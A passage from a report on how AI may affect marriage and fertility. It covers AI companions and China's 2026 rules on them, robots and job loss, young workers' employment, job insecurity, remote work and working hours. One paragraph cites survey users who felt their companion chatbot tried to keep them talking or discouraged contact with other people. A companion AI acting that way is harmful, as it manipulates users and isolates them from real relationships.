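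Elon Musk, whose company xAI sells companions through its chatbot Grok, predicted in August 2025 that they would raise the birth rate, and said xAI would program them to do so. He offered no evidence. A developer could plausibly make a companion encourage its user to go on dates, since Kirk and colleagues showed that small changes inside a model alter how people relate to it. But developers mostly have a commercial incentive not to, because a user who finds a partner may stop paying. In the Elon University survey, 27 per cent of companion users felt that their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking, though only 6 per cent felt that it discouraged them from talking to other people.

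### China's rules

China has the first national rules written specifically for AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and they exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

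- Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under 18, and they need a parent's consent to offer other companions to children under 14.
- They may not design a service to replace real social contact, encourage emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships.
- They must make clear that the user is talking to AI, remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily.
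- They must step in when a user seems suicidal, and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- They must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a service to close. The rules do not ban romantic companions for adults. The largest companies went further than the rules required, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a romantic companion doesn't encourage dependence. According to ThePrint's *China has banned AI companions. Will it help boost fertility rates?* (2026), ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen switched off the personas that users had created, and Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so in June.

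Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) gives the official aims of China's rules as the healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Raising births is not among them. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, stresses emotional dependence and the withdrawal of young people from real relationships. It cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people.

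Many people outside the government suspect that China's rules on AI companions are also meant to raise the birth rate. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that links the rules to the shrinking population. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the newspaper that regulators worry about chatbots taking people "out of the marriage market". A designer in Chengdu's video industry told Fortune (2026) that the authorities ban any app that makes women too absorbed to have children. Chinese companion apps are especially popular with women, which makes the suspicion easier to understand.

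The text of China's rules gives only weak support to the theory that they were meant to raise marriage and birth rates. A government that mainly wanted more marriages would have restricted virtual partners for adults of marrying age, but the outright ban applies to minors, and other provisions protect the elderly. China's leaders also had little reason to hide such a motive, since they say openly that they want more births when they pay cash to parents of small children. The clauses about real relationships are consistent with either raising marriage rates or protecting vulnerable users.

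The closures could still help researchers test whether AI companions keep people out of unions, because millions of people lost a companion within a few weeks for reasons unrelated to their own lives. If companions do have this effect, former users' rates of dating and marriage should rise relative to those of similar people who never had one. Some users have tried to move their chat histories to other apps, which would make the comparison less clear. Any effect on births could not appear before the spring of 2027.

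### How large could the effect be?

No study has measured how many people stay single because of an AI companion, but simple arithmetic shows how large the number would have to be to matter. The fall in the TFR is roughly

share of young adults who use companions × share of users who never form a union as a result × children each would have had

Suppose 15 per cent of young adults use companions, a tenth of those users never form a union as a result, and they would otherwise have had 1.5 children each on average. The TFR then falls by 0.15 × 0.10 × 1.5, or about 0.02. If half of the users never form a union, it falls by about 0.11. The table repeats the calculation for Pew's 4 per cent and for a scenario in which half of young adults use companions.

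| Share who use companions | A tenth never form a union | Half never form a union |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 15% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.38 |

A loss of 0.02 in the total fertility rate would be hard to see in yearly statistics, since South Korea's rate rose by more than twice that in 2025 alone. A loss of 0.11 would equal about a fifth of the American decline between 2007 and 2024, which was about 0.5.

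The trials allow a rough check on the middle row. Kirk and colleagues classed participants as showing signs of dependence if they grew sadder at parting from the AI even as they liked it less. There was one extra case for every 11 people who had personal conversations with a warm version of the AI, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold version. If every extra case were a person who gave up on finding a partner, which goes far beyond what the trial measured, the share would be about 9 per cent. That is close to the lower scenario, and the evidence so far does not support a figure of half.

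The estimate could be too high, because people who prefer a chatbot to a partner might have had fewer than 1.5 children anyway, and some would have children without a union. It could also be too low. The 15 per cent comes from people who already had partners, and single people may use companions more. The estimate also assumes that anyone who would have married a user who withdrew from dating finds someone else. If these people stayed single too, and men and women withdrew at the same rate, the two middle figures would nearly double, to 0.04 and 0.22. If couples copy the family sizes around them, the effect would grow further, by about a quarter in the earlier example.

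By the same calculation, the TFR would rise by about 0.02 if practice with a chatbot led a tenth of users into a union they would never otherwise have formed.

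## Job loss, wages and insecurity

AI could also affect families through work, even when the people in them never use a chatbot. In *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026) asked nearly 8,000 American adults to judge randomly varied descriptions of a life. Among people aged 25 to 34 who had never married and had no children, a fulfilling career, ample money and owning a home all mattered much more than having children. Anything that delays those goals could delay births too.

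The model of family size links births to a couple's income, which partner earns it and the risk of losing it. Work also affects whether people become couples. The gap between men's and women's pay changes what each gains from marrying, and young people without steady work tend to stay in their parents' home, which makes it harder to form a couple. Economists have studied these effects for industrial robots, imports and energy booms, and most of what anyone can say about AI is inferred from those cases.

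### Industrial robots in the United States

Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, compared 741 American commuting zones (areas where people both live and work) from 2005 to 2016. Nobody records how many robots each area has, so they estimated it. For each industry, they multiplied its share of the area's workers in 1990 by the number of robots per thousand workers in that industry nationally, then added up the results. If a tenth of an area's workers made cars and car plants had 50 robots per thousand workers, the car industry would add 5 to that area's figure.

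Firms buy more robots when business is good, and good business could itself affect families. The economists therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries to predict American adoption. The table shows the estimated effect of an extra 1.9 robots per thousand workers (one standard deviation).

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Men's income | −5.8% |
| Women's income | −1.6% (not significant) |
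| Share of people married | −1% (not significant) |
| Share divorced | +9% |
| Share cohabiting | +10% |
| Births to married women | −12% |
| Births to unmarried women | +15% |
| All births | No change |

Robots reduced men's pay more than women's, and the share of people with jobs rose. This is probably because robots replaced well-paid factory work while new jobs opened in services, where pay is lower and women compete on more equal terms. Cohabitation and divorce then became more common, and more births took place outside marriage.

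Two theories could explain the shift. In Gary Becker's theory of marriage, couples gain by specialising, so marriage is worth less to a woman when her pay rises relative to a man's. The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued instead that marriage declines when men's own earnings fall. Robots lowered men's pay both in absolute terms and relative to women's, and Anelli and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

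The American average rose by only 1.1 robots per thousand workers over the whole period, compared with the increase of 1.9 used in the table, so the national effects would be a little over half of those shown. The finding of no change in total births is also imprecise, with a margin of error of roughly 7 per cent in either direction.

Areas that later gained more robots did not already show these trends in the 1980s, which supports the view that robots caused them. The estimates for completed fertility are weaker. Among women aged 45 and over, robots were associated with 3.7 per cent fewer children for married women and 21 per cent more for unmarried women. But the survey did not record past marriages, so a woman who had children while married and then divorced counts as unmarried.

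### Robots in Sweden and elsewhere

*Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026) used register data to follow more than six million people aged 18 to 45 between 1994 and 2017, and matched each worker to the number of robots in their industry. On average, robots made little difference. One standard deviation more robots lowered an employed man's chance of having a first child in a given year by 4 per cent, and changed the chances of other births, marriage and divorce by no more than 3 per cent.

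The small average combines opposite effects for more and less educated people. Among male graduates, the same increase in robots raised the chance of a first child by 5 per cent and lowered the chance of divorce by 12 per cent. Among men with only basic schooling, a first child became 6 per cent less likely and divorce 6 per cent more likely. Female graduates also had more children and divorced less, while women with basic schooling divorced slightly more but had about as many children as before.

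The effects were larger for people who had left a robotised industry and had no job. To separate the effect of robots from other changes in Swedish industry, the researchers used robot adoption in Finland to predict adoption in Sweden. By this method, these men were 17 per cent less likely to have a first child, and these women were 12 per cent less likely. The men were also 13 per cent less likely to marry and 7 per cent more likely to divorce. The method is imprecise. The 12 per cent figure for women and the differences in first births between education groups are within the margin of error, but the lower divorce rate among graduates is not.

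Sweden's total fertility rate fell from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024. Matysiak and colleagues conclude that robots explain very little of this fall, because too few people lost work for long. Strong unions and generous benefits may also have given Swedish families more protection than American families had. Swedish registers did not record cohabitation until 2011, so the study cannot show whether robots led couples to live together instead of marrying, as they did in the United States.

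Regional studies find a similar split. Anna Matysiak, Daniela Bellani and Honorata Bogusz (2023) found that robots lowered births in European regions that were heavily industrial, less educated or technologically behind, but that births rose in prosperous regions with skilled populations. *Robots, Jobs, and Optimal Fertility Timing* (Costanzo, 2025) found no average effect on the age at which European women had their first child. Women had children earlier in regions with many low-skilled or high-skilled workers and later in regions where most workers had medium skills. *Crisis or New Norm* (2026) uses Chinese survey data from 2006 to 2018 and links robots to later marriage, more cohabitation and divorce, and less desire for children.

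### Imports, coal and fracking

Factory workers have lost jobs to foreign competitors as well as to machines. In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) studied American areas that faced growing competition from imported goods between 1990 and 2014. Imports cut young men's employment and earnings more than young women's. Marriage and births fell, a larger share of mothers were unmarried, and a larger share of children grew up in poor single-parent homes.

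Births fell in response to import competition, whereas Anelli and colleagues found no overall change in births from robots. One possible reason is that import competition destroyed jobs outright, while areas with more robots gained enough service jobs to raise total employment.

Energy booms are the reverse case, because they raised the pay of men without degrees. During the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s, marriage rates and births to married couples rose, while births outside marriage fell. Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson found in *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility* (2018) that during the fracking boom of the 2000s, when new drilling methods opened up oil and gas fields across the United States, births rose among both married and unmarried women, but marriage did not. Anelli and colleagues suggest that social norms had changed between the two booms.

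Births therefore seem to rise and fall with men's earnings, but higher earnings may no longer increase marriage much. If AI raised the pay of male electricians and builders, for example, the fracking evidence suggests that births would rise but marriages would not.

The pay of women relative to men also affects births. Jessamyn Schaller (2016) found that births rise when men's job prospects improve and fall, by a smaller amount, when women's improve. Shourian (2025) finds that when women's wages rise relative to men's, highly skilled women are the most likely to remain childless while young. But by the end of the childbearing years, the reduction in births is larger among low-skilled women, partly because some of them never married.

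### Evidence on AI and families

No study appears to have measured how workers' exposure to generative AI has affected their childbearing, marriage, cohabitation or when they leave home. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, a broad review published in September 2026, uses the American robot study as its evidence on households.

The closest to a direct study is *Artificial intelligence and population growth*, which compares Chinese cities from 2008 to 2020. Where AI development doubled, yearly population growth was 0.24 percentage points higher. This is weak evidence about births, because cities with a growing technology industry attract migrants. *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Lin and Liu, 2026) finds that wages rose where Chinese employers advertised more AI jobs, which would give people a reason to move there. The population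 data also end before chatbots reached the public.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a more optimistic model, in which AI makes workers more productive, their pay rises and they have slightly more children. Wages and births fall only if firms can replace workers with AI very easily. The threshold is an elasticity of substitution of about 3, which means that when AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 3 per cent more AI per worker. The paper treats such a high value as implausible, but the elasticity might well be higher for a system that could do most of the tasks in an office job. The model also predicts that births rise when people work less, but births usually fall in recessions.

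Researchers in Sweden or Finland could repeat the register study with exposure to AI in place of robots. They would need data on which workers use AI, as well as which workers could use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that exposure scores explain only part of the difference in use between occupations, and that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use AI.

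### Office work, women and graduates

Industrial robots mostly replaced men without degrees, whereas generative AI is spreading first among educated office workers. In the survey reported in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), nearly 50 per cent of American workers with postgraduate degrees used generative AI at work in December 2024, compared with roughly 20 per cent of those with a high-school diploma or some college. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that women's jobs are on average more exposed to AI than men's.

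Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI may gain or lose from it. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) cites an International Monetary Fund report which found that women and educated workers hold more of the exposed jobs, but also more of the jobs in which AI makes the worker more productive. A teacher may keep her job and prepare lessons faster with AI, while a clerk whose main task is typing up records may lose hers.

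If AI cut women's pay more than men's, Becker's theory of marriage would predict more marriages, and births could also rise under the formula for family size. Schaller's results suggest that any rise in births would be smaller than the fall caused by an equal loss of pay among men. Births might not rise at all where couples depend on two salaries. Matysiak and colleagues note that women's earnings have become central to a household's security, so a woman who loses her job may put off having a child.

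Robots displaced many workers who already had a trade and often a family. But the evidence of harm from AI so far is strongest for people looking for their first job, most of whom don't yet have a partner or a child.

### Young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19 per cent relative to the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

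The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or grown where AI mostly assists the worker. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has widened since.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap shrinks after adjusting for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

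Other evidence is mixed. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, also finds fewer early-career hires in exposed industries in government records, though some of the changes began around the pandemic. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI does not appear to be driving the weak job market for graduates, and notes that more graduates were in jobs that need no degree in 2017 than are now. Hartley and colleagues find no significant effect of AI on job advertisements or layoffs in exposed occupations. Their layoff result is compatible with the payroll study, because firms can come to employ fewer young people by not replacing those who leave.

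As a rough calculation, suppose that 40 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 would normally be in exposed occupations. A 19 per cent shortfall in those occupations would equal about 8 per cent of the age group's jobs. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that nobody who misses out finds other work. In the Swedish registers, employed women were 1.76 times as likely as women without jobs to have a first child in a given year, so going without work would cut that chance by about 43 per cent. Births at these ages would then fall by about 3 per cent (0.076 × 0.43).

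American women have roughly 0.25 children each between 22 and 25, so the total fertility rate (TFR) would fall by less than 0.01. Job losses among young men could double that fall. Job losses on the same scale among women of every age would lower a TFR of 1.6 by about 0.05. All these figures are probably too high, because most people who miss out on one job find another, and because Sweden bases much of its parental benefit on earlier pay, which gives women there a reason to work before having a child.

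The present gap is therefore too small to show up in national birth rates. It would matter more if people who started late remained behind in their thirties. Matysiak and colleagues expect generative AI to delay family life substantially further, because early careers strongly affect when people start families. A commentary in Caixin Global (2025) similarly predicts that in China AI will delay first jobs, lengthen education and worsen already low fertility.

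### Leaving the parental home

If AI affects young people's jobs, their living arrangements should change before birth rates do. In a Federal Reserve survey reported by Fortune (2026), 49 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 lived with their parents, though many people that age are still students.

Greg Kaplan's *Moving Back Home* (2012) provides some of the best evidence that work affects whether young people live with their parents. Kaplan built a month-by-month record of where young Americans who had not gone to college lived and worked, and found that changes in their jobs accounted for most moves in and out of the parental home. Living with parents served as insurance for people who lost work, particularly those from poorer families. But differences in preference explained most of the variation in who lived at home at any one time.

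Housing can also affect whether people work. Fortune (2026) describes research by Penrose, which found that American men without degrees who live with their parents are 20 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work than those who live independently. High rents seem to contribute both to living with parents and to being out of the labour force. A 10 per cent rise in rents is associated with a fall of half a percentage point in the share of these men in the labour force, perhaps because men who move back in with their parents have less need of a wage. On early estimates, housing costs could explain about a third of the fall in employment among men without degrees.

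The New York Sun reports that a record 25.2 million Americans under 35 lived with their parents in 2025 and that most of them were working. High rents already keep many young adults at home, and a rise in youth unemployment would keep more there. AI that raised young people's pay would help them move out only if rents didn't rise as fast.

### Fear of losing a job

Many workers already think they face the kind of income risk that leads couples to delay births in economic models. Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, respondents put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 per cent. Those who used generative AI at work put it at 25 per cent, and the figure was 3.2 percentage points higher for each extra ten hours of weekly use.

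Young people are particularly worried about AI. Pew Research Center surveys show growing concern among young adults in the U.S. (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*), and 55 per cent of Americans under 30 are now more concerned than excited about AI (Stan 2026, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*).

An example with invented numbers shows why a risk of this size can delay a birth. Suppose a child is worth 30 to a couple if they keep their jobs and −50 if one of them loses work, and p is the chance of a job loss in the next two years. Having the child now is worth 30(1 − p) − 50p, or 30 − 80p. Waiting two years, and then having a child only if both still have their jobs, is worth 27(1 − p), because the delay reduces the child's value by a tenth. Waiting is better when p is above 3/53, or about 6 per cent. At the average worker's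 20 per cent, having the child now is worth 14 and waiting 21.6.

In this example, four out of five couples who wait still have the child later, so fear mostly postpones births. But uncertainty about AI may not end the way a recession does. A couple who still see a 20 per cent risk after two years would wait again, and some would eventually be too old to have the child. Workers' estimates of their risk also vary widely. Among those who don't use AI at work, 53 per cent put their risk below 5 per cent, and in the example they would have the child without waiting.

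The best causal evidence comes from France, which taxed firms that dismissed workers over 50. In 1999, the government raised this tax only for firms with 50 or more employees. These firms became more likely to dismiss younger workers instead, and those workers felt less secure. *A Natural Experiment on Job Insecurity and Fertility in France* (Clark and Lepinteur, 2022) compared these younger workers with workers of the same ages in smaller firms, in a sample of 1,040 people under 50 who lived with a spouse or partner.

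Slightly less than 7 per cent of the sample had a new child in a given year. Insecurity lowered that chance by 3.7 percentage points, or about half. The estimate is very imprecise, with a likely range of 0.7 to 6.6 points, or about a tenth of the usual rate to nearly all of it. The data end in 2001, so they cannot show whether these couples had the children later.

Clark and Lepinteur found that job insecurity led parents to have fewer additional children but did not stop couples from having a first child. The effect appeared only among better-paid and better-educated workers, the group most exposed to AI. The study covers only established couples, so it cannot show whether insecurity stops single people from finding a partner.

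### Gaps between graduates and everyone else

Adserà, a demographer at Princeton, argues that AI may widen the gap in family life between more and less educated people. In her account, AI makes highly skilled workers more productive and takes over tasks done by people with mid-level education. Graduates may delay having children but can eventually afford them. Less educated people with insecure jobs may struggle to find a partner, have fewer children than they want and separate more often. Because graduates tend to marry other graduates, the gap between households would grow more than the gap between individual workers.

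When less educated men lost jobs in the past, teenage births sometimes rose, which offset part of the fall in births within marriage. Adserà thinks this is less likely now that teenage births are rare. In the American robot study, too, total births held steady because births outside marriage rose, mainly among women under 30. If AI cut men's earnings in the same way today, births outside marriage might rise less, leaving total births lower.

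Inequality can also discourage marriage among people whose own pay hasn't fallen. Tara Watson and Sara McLanahan (2011) found that low-income American men were less likely to marry if they lived in a rich city, and that relative income accounted for half of the marriage gap between men with low and high incomes. They suggest that couples wait until they reach a standard of living set by the people around them. AI that made some workers in a city much richer could raise that standard for everyone else.

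The payroll data do not yet fit Adserà's forecast neatly, because the young people falling behind are mostly in office occupations that recruit graduates. Both could hold if AI hurts graduates early in their careers and rewards those who gain experience. Graduates would then start families later, while people without degrees would face lower pay for longer. But if firms stopped training beginners, fewer graduates would reach the well-paid jobs that Adserà expects to protect them, and the educational gap in family life could narrow because graduates had fewer children.

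## Working hours, remote work and the career cost of children

AI could change the cost of having a child even for people whose jobs and hourly pay it doesn't affect. That cost also depends on how long and predictable a parent's working hours are, and on whether they can do some of the work at home.

### The motherhood penalty

Mothers' earnings usually fall after a first birth and stay lower for years, while fathers' earnings barely change. Economists call this the motherhood penalty. *Workplace Flexibility and the Motherhood Penalty* (Basso, De Paola and colleagues, 2026) followed Italians born between 1974 and 1979 who had worked for at least three years before they turned 30. The women earned 89 per cent as much as the men at 25 and 70 per cent as much at 40. Without the penalty, the ratio would have stayed roughly flat.

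Goldin attributes much of the remaining pay gap between men and women to what she calls greedy jobs, which pay disproportionately more for long or unpredictable hours. A lawyer who is available to clients for 50 hours a week may earn far more per hour than one who works 30. Couples in such jobs have a financial reason for only one partner to cut back on work to care for a child.

Suppose two partners each work 40 hours a week and earn 100. After a birth they need to cut their combined hours from 80 to 60. The table compares an ordinary job, where pay is proportional to hours, with a greedy job, where 1 per cent more hours brings about 1.3 per cent more pay (an invented figure).

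| How they split 60 hours | Joint pay, ordinary jobs | Joint pay, greedy jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 150 | 138 |
| 40 and 20 | 150 | 141 |
| 50 and 10 | 150 | 150 |

In greedy jobs, which pay more per hour to people who work long hours, the couple earn 9 per cent more if one partner works longer than before and the other nearly stops. The partner who nearly stops is usually the mother. She then loses experience and promotions as well as hours, so her earnings stay lower long after she has time to work again.

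Changes to working arrangements can shrink the child penalty. In 2009 Australia gave mothers the right to ask for shorter hours on permanent, predictable contracts. Gulek and Langer (2026), in *Effect of Remote Work on the Child Penalty*, cite a study which found that the law raised mothers' labour force participation by 8 percentage points and cut the penalty in hours worked by 22 per cent.

### What remote work does for mothers' careers

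The pandemic was a much larger natural experiment, because some jobs moved home and others couldn't. About 30 per cent of American workdays are now remote.

Basso and colleagues linked records of every remote-work contract in Italy to workers' earnings and families. They compared mothers in industries and places where remote work was easy with mothers elsewhere, before and after 2020. They estimated that a remote contract offset about 77 per cent of the earnings a mother lost around childbirth, mostly because she worked more weeks and was less likely to go part-time. The gain was about 3,200 euros a year in greedy occupations and 1,400 in others. A father's access to remote work reduced the mother's loss by almost as much as her own did, although his earnings didn't change.

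The American results look weaker. Gulek and Langer compared occupations by how much the share of job advertisements offering remote work rose after the pandemic. In the average remote occupation, mothers worked about 2 per cent more hours, which removed a sixth of the child penalty in hours. Their employment, income and hourly wages did not clearly change.

Much of this difference comes from the units. The Italian figure is for mothers with remote contracts, while the American one averages over everyone in an occupation, including people who still commute. If an occupation went from no remote work to all remote, the American estimate would imply about 23 per cent more hours, while the Italian gain was 24 per cent of earnings before the birth. The American figure is a long extrapolation, and in the American data the extra hours did not clearly bring extra pay.

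In American time diaries, the time mothers in remote occupations spent looking after a child while doing paid work rose from 12 minutes a day in 2016–19 to 31 in 2022–24. For fathers, it rose from 13 minutes to 23. Gulek and Langer think that such interruptions make work less productive, which would hold down pay.

### Remote work and births

Remote work should raise births if it reduces the harm that having a child does to a parent's career. *Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in an international survey, in Americans' stated plans to have children and in American census data.

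In an earlier version of the same paper, Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2026) describe the survey, which covered 11,314 people aged 20 to 45 in 38 countries between November 2024 and February 2025. They calculated lifetime fertility by adding the number of children each person had to the number they still planned to have. Among women living with a partner, the average was 2.09 when neither partner worked from home and 2.55 when both did so at least one day a week. After adjustment for age, education, employment and other differences, the gap was 0.32 children. In a larger American survey, the gap was 0.47.

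Each total includes children people plan to have, and people often have fewer children than they plan. But women who worked from home had also had more babies since 2023, by 0.037 per woman, compared with an average of 0.150.

Selection is a more serious problem. Parents look for jobs that let them work from home, so having children may lead to remote work instead of the reverse. People who worked from home four days a week had no more children than those who did so one day a week. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that a single day provides most of the benefit, because it allows a parent to take a child to the dentist or wait in for a plumber. But the same pattern would appear if people who wanted a family chose employers with some flexibility.

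Davis and colleagues asked American workers how a lasting change in their ability to work from home would affect how many children they planned to have. Women aged 20 to 39 planned an average of 0.15 more children if they gained that ability and 0.10 fewer if they lost it. The survey compares each woman's plans with and without the change, so differences between women who have remote jobs and those who don't can't explain the result. However, the wording could suggest a link between remote work and having children, which could influence the answers, and the women didn't have to act on what they said.

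The answers are also much smaller than the fertility gap between people who work from home and people who don't. In the earlier version, American women who worked from home had a lifetime fertility 0.40 children higher than similar women who didn't. If gaining remote work adds only 0.15, about three-fifths of that gap reflects who gets remote jobs.

The census data give the best of the three tests, because they record births and follow changes over time. Davis and colleagues compared how birth rates changed between 2017–19 and 2023–24 for women in different occupations and states. Where the share of job advertisements offering remote work rose by 10 percentage points, the yearly birth rate rose by 4.5 per cent. If remote work caused this, its lasting increase since the pandemic led to 68,000 extra American births in 2024. That is about 1.9 per cent of all births, and it adds about 0.03 to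 the total fertility rate. The earlier version's estimate was 200,000 or more, based on the gap between people who do and don't work from home.

Changing occupation is harder than asking for a day at home, and nobody choosing a career before 2020 knew which jobs would go remote. Oster, an economist who writes for parents, makes a similar point about an occupation-based test in the earlier version. She thinks the test removes some of the concern about selection.

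One remaining concern is that the occupations that went remote are mostly graduate ones, and births in them may have been on a different path anyway. A similar problem arose in research on mothers' employment. Harrington and Kahn (2025), in *Has the Rise of Work from Home Reduced the Motherhood Penalty*, found that mothers' employment rose relative to other women's among graduates in subjects where remote work spread before the pandemic. But Gulek and Langer found that the motherhood employment penalty in occupations that later went remote had been shrinking since 2001. Once they allowed for that trend, the apparent benefit of remote work disappeared.

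Aksoy and colleagues also found that people aged 30 to 45 in remote-friendly occupations were already having more babies in 2017–19, when few employers offered remote work. That could be an early effect of remote work, or it could mean that people in these careers have children later, so more of their births fall after 30.

Italian data provide a check on the American figures. For the four years after 2019, Basso and colleagues followed women who had been working that year, and compared them with women who were working in 2015. Among women who already had a small child, a remote contract led to an average of 0.12 more children (15 per cent). Among childless women it led to 0.04 more (3 per cent), and the effect shrank over the four years, so some of those first births had only come earlier than they otherwise would have. The father's access to remote work made no difference to births.

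Overall, remote work raised Italy's TFR by an estimated 0.014, or 1.2 per cent, and the estimated rise would be 3.9 per cent if everyone who could work from home did so. The Italian and American estimates are fairly similar, and both are small. The Italian rise is about a twentieth of the fall in the country's fertility since 2008.

Aksoy and colleagues calculate that South Korea and Japan could raise births by 4 to 5 per cent if remote work became as common there as in Britain, Canada and the United States. They base this estimate on the difference in fertility between survey respondents who work remotely and those who don't. It is probably too high, because the two groups may also differ in other ways that affect how many children they have.

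Remote work might also help people marry. In a survey of 3,000 American women, Stone and Ozimek found that remote workers were more likely to plan to marry within a year. They speculate that remote workers can more easily move to where a partner lives. The association may also arise because women who are about to marry look for jobs they can take with them.

### Do people who use AI work less?

An AI tool that halves the time needed to write a report could let a parent leave work early, or the employer could ask for two reports. Studies of working hours have found both longer and shorter weeks.

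Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used one-day activity diaries from about 124,000 Americans, collected between 2004 and 2023. They ranked occupations by how closely their tasks match the content of AI patents. After ChatGPT was released, the weekly working hours of people in occupations at the 75th percentile of this ranking rose by 3.75 relative to those of people at the 25th percentile. The higher-ranked group gave up leisure, especially socialising, relaxing and travelling. Hours rose most where a few employers dominated local hiring, which suggests that workers who could easily change employers kept more of the benefit from AI.

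The estimate is hard to attribute to chatbots. It amounts to nearly a tenth of a full-time week, and the data end in 2023, when most workers had never used a chatbot at work. Exposed occupations are also the ones that went remote, which may be why their hours changed.

Studies that observe AI users directly find shorter hours or no change. In Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues' *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, 66 firms gave randomly chosen staff, out of 7,137 office workers, an AI assistant for email, meetings and writing. After three months, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside their regular hours. A study of about 25,000 Danish employees in eleven occupations exposed to AI found minimal effects on hours and pay in 2023 and 2024, according to The Decoder.

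*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in mid-2025. Those who had used AI at work in the past week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, though about half saved no time. Less experienced workers, who are the most likely to be starting families, saved more.

Workers did not use the time saved to produce more, and Suh and Oh conclude that they mostly took it as leisure on the job. Such leisure does little for a mother who finishes her work at four but can't leave until six. If she works from home, she may be able to use the time to collect a child from school. AI and remote work could therefore help parents more together than separately, though no study has tested this.

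Employers can also easily take back these savings. The time saved averages about 1.4 per cent of working hours, or 34 minutes a week, across all South Korean workers, including those who don't use AI. Once managers learn how long a task takes with AI, they can raise the workload to match.

AI could also change how greedy a job is. Goldin's example of a job that stopped being greedy is American pharmacy. Computer records and standard products let one pharmacist take over from another, so a pharmacist who works part-time now earns almost as much per hour as one who works full-time. AI that kept good notes on every client could let lawyers and consultants take over from one another in the same way. But if AI lets one person manage work that used to need a team, clients may depend on that person more.

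### Monitoring and scheduling

Employers also use AI to supervise staff. The sudden move to remote work in 2020 led many firms to buy monitoring software. Jiang and colleagues found that, among jobs that people could do at home, hours rose more in those with greater exposure to AI monitoring, especially tools that direct or evaluate workers. The pandemic changed much else in these jobs, so the result is only suggestive.

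Monitoring software could take away some of the flexibility that remote work gives parents. The American diaries show mothers minding children during paid hours, which is possible only if employers tolerate interruptions. Software that records every pause would make these mothers appear to perform poorly, even if they finished their work in the evening.

Adserà thinks monitoring and automated scheduling could raise or lower births, because they can offer flexibility but can also place round-the-clock demands on parents of young children. A shop could use scheduling software to let staff swap hours easily, or to call them in at short notice when the shop gets busy. A parent who depends on a nursery can't easily accept a shift that starts in two hours. Nobody appears to have measured how monitoring or scheduling software affects births.

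### Remote jobs and exposure to AI

The jobs that suit remote work are largely the jobs that AI can do, because work done entirely through a screen has digital instructions and results and needs no physical labor. In Gulek and Langer's data, remote work grew by more than 20 percentage points in computer, legal and marketing occupations and hardly at all in low-skilled ones. AI is also spreading first among educated office workers, and Suh and Oh found that it saves the most time in professional and administrative jobs. The overlap is weaker for individuals, since Bick and colleagues found large differences in AI use between people who do very similar work.

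If AI displaced workers from these jobs, some of the most family-friendly work would disappear. The American estimate gives a rough ceiling on the births that would be lost for that reason. If remote work fell back to its pre-pandemic level and everyone affected found equally well-paid work on site, there would be about 68,000 fewer births a year, lowering the TFR by 0.03. The effects of lost income and insecurity would be additional.

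Workers could lose the option of working from home long before they lost their jobs. Employers offer it partly to attract and keep staff, and they have less reason to when many people compete for each vacancy. Based on the plans American women reported, those who can now work from home would have 0.10 fewer children on average if they lost the option.

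## Income that does not come from work

AI could also change family size if its profits reach people as dividends or government payments. In the formula for family size, such non-wage income always raises the number of children. Economists have tested this prediction using lottery prizes, Alaska's yearly dividend, house prices and payments to new parents.

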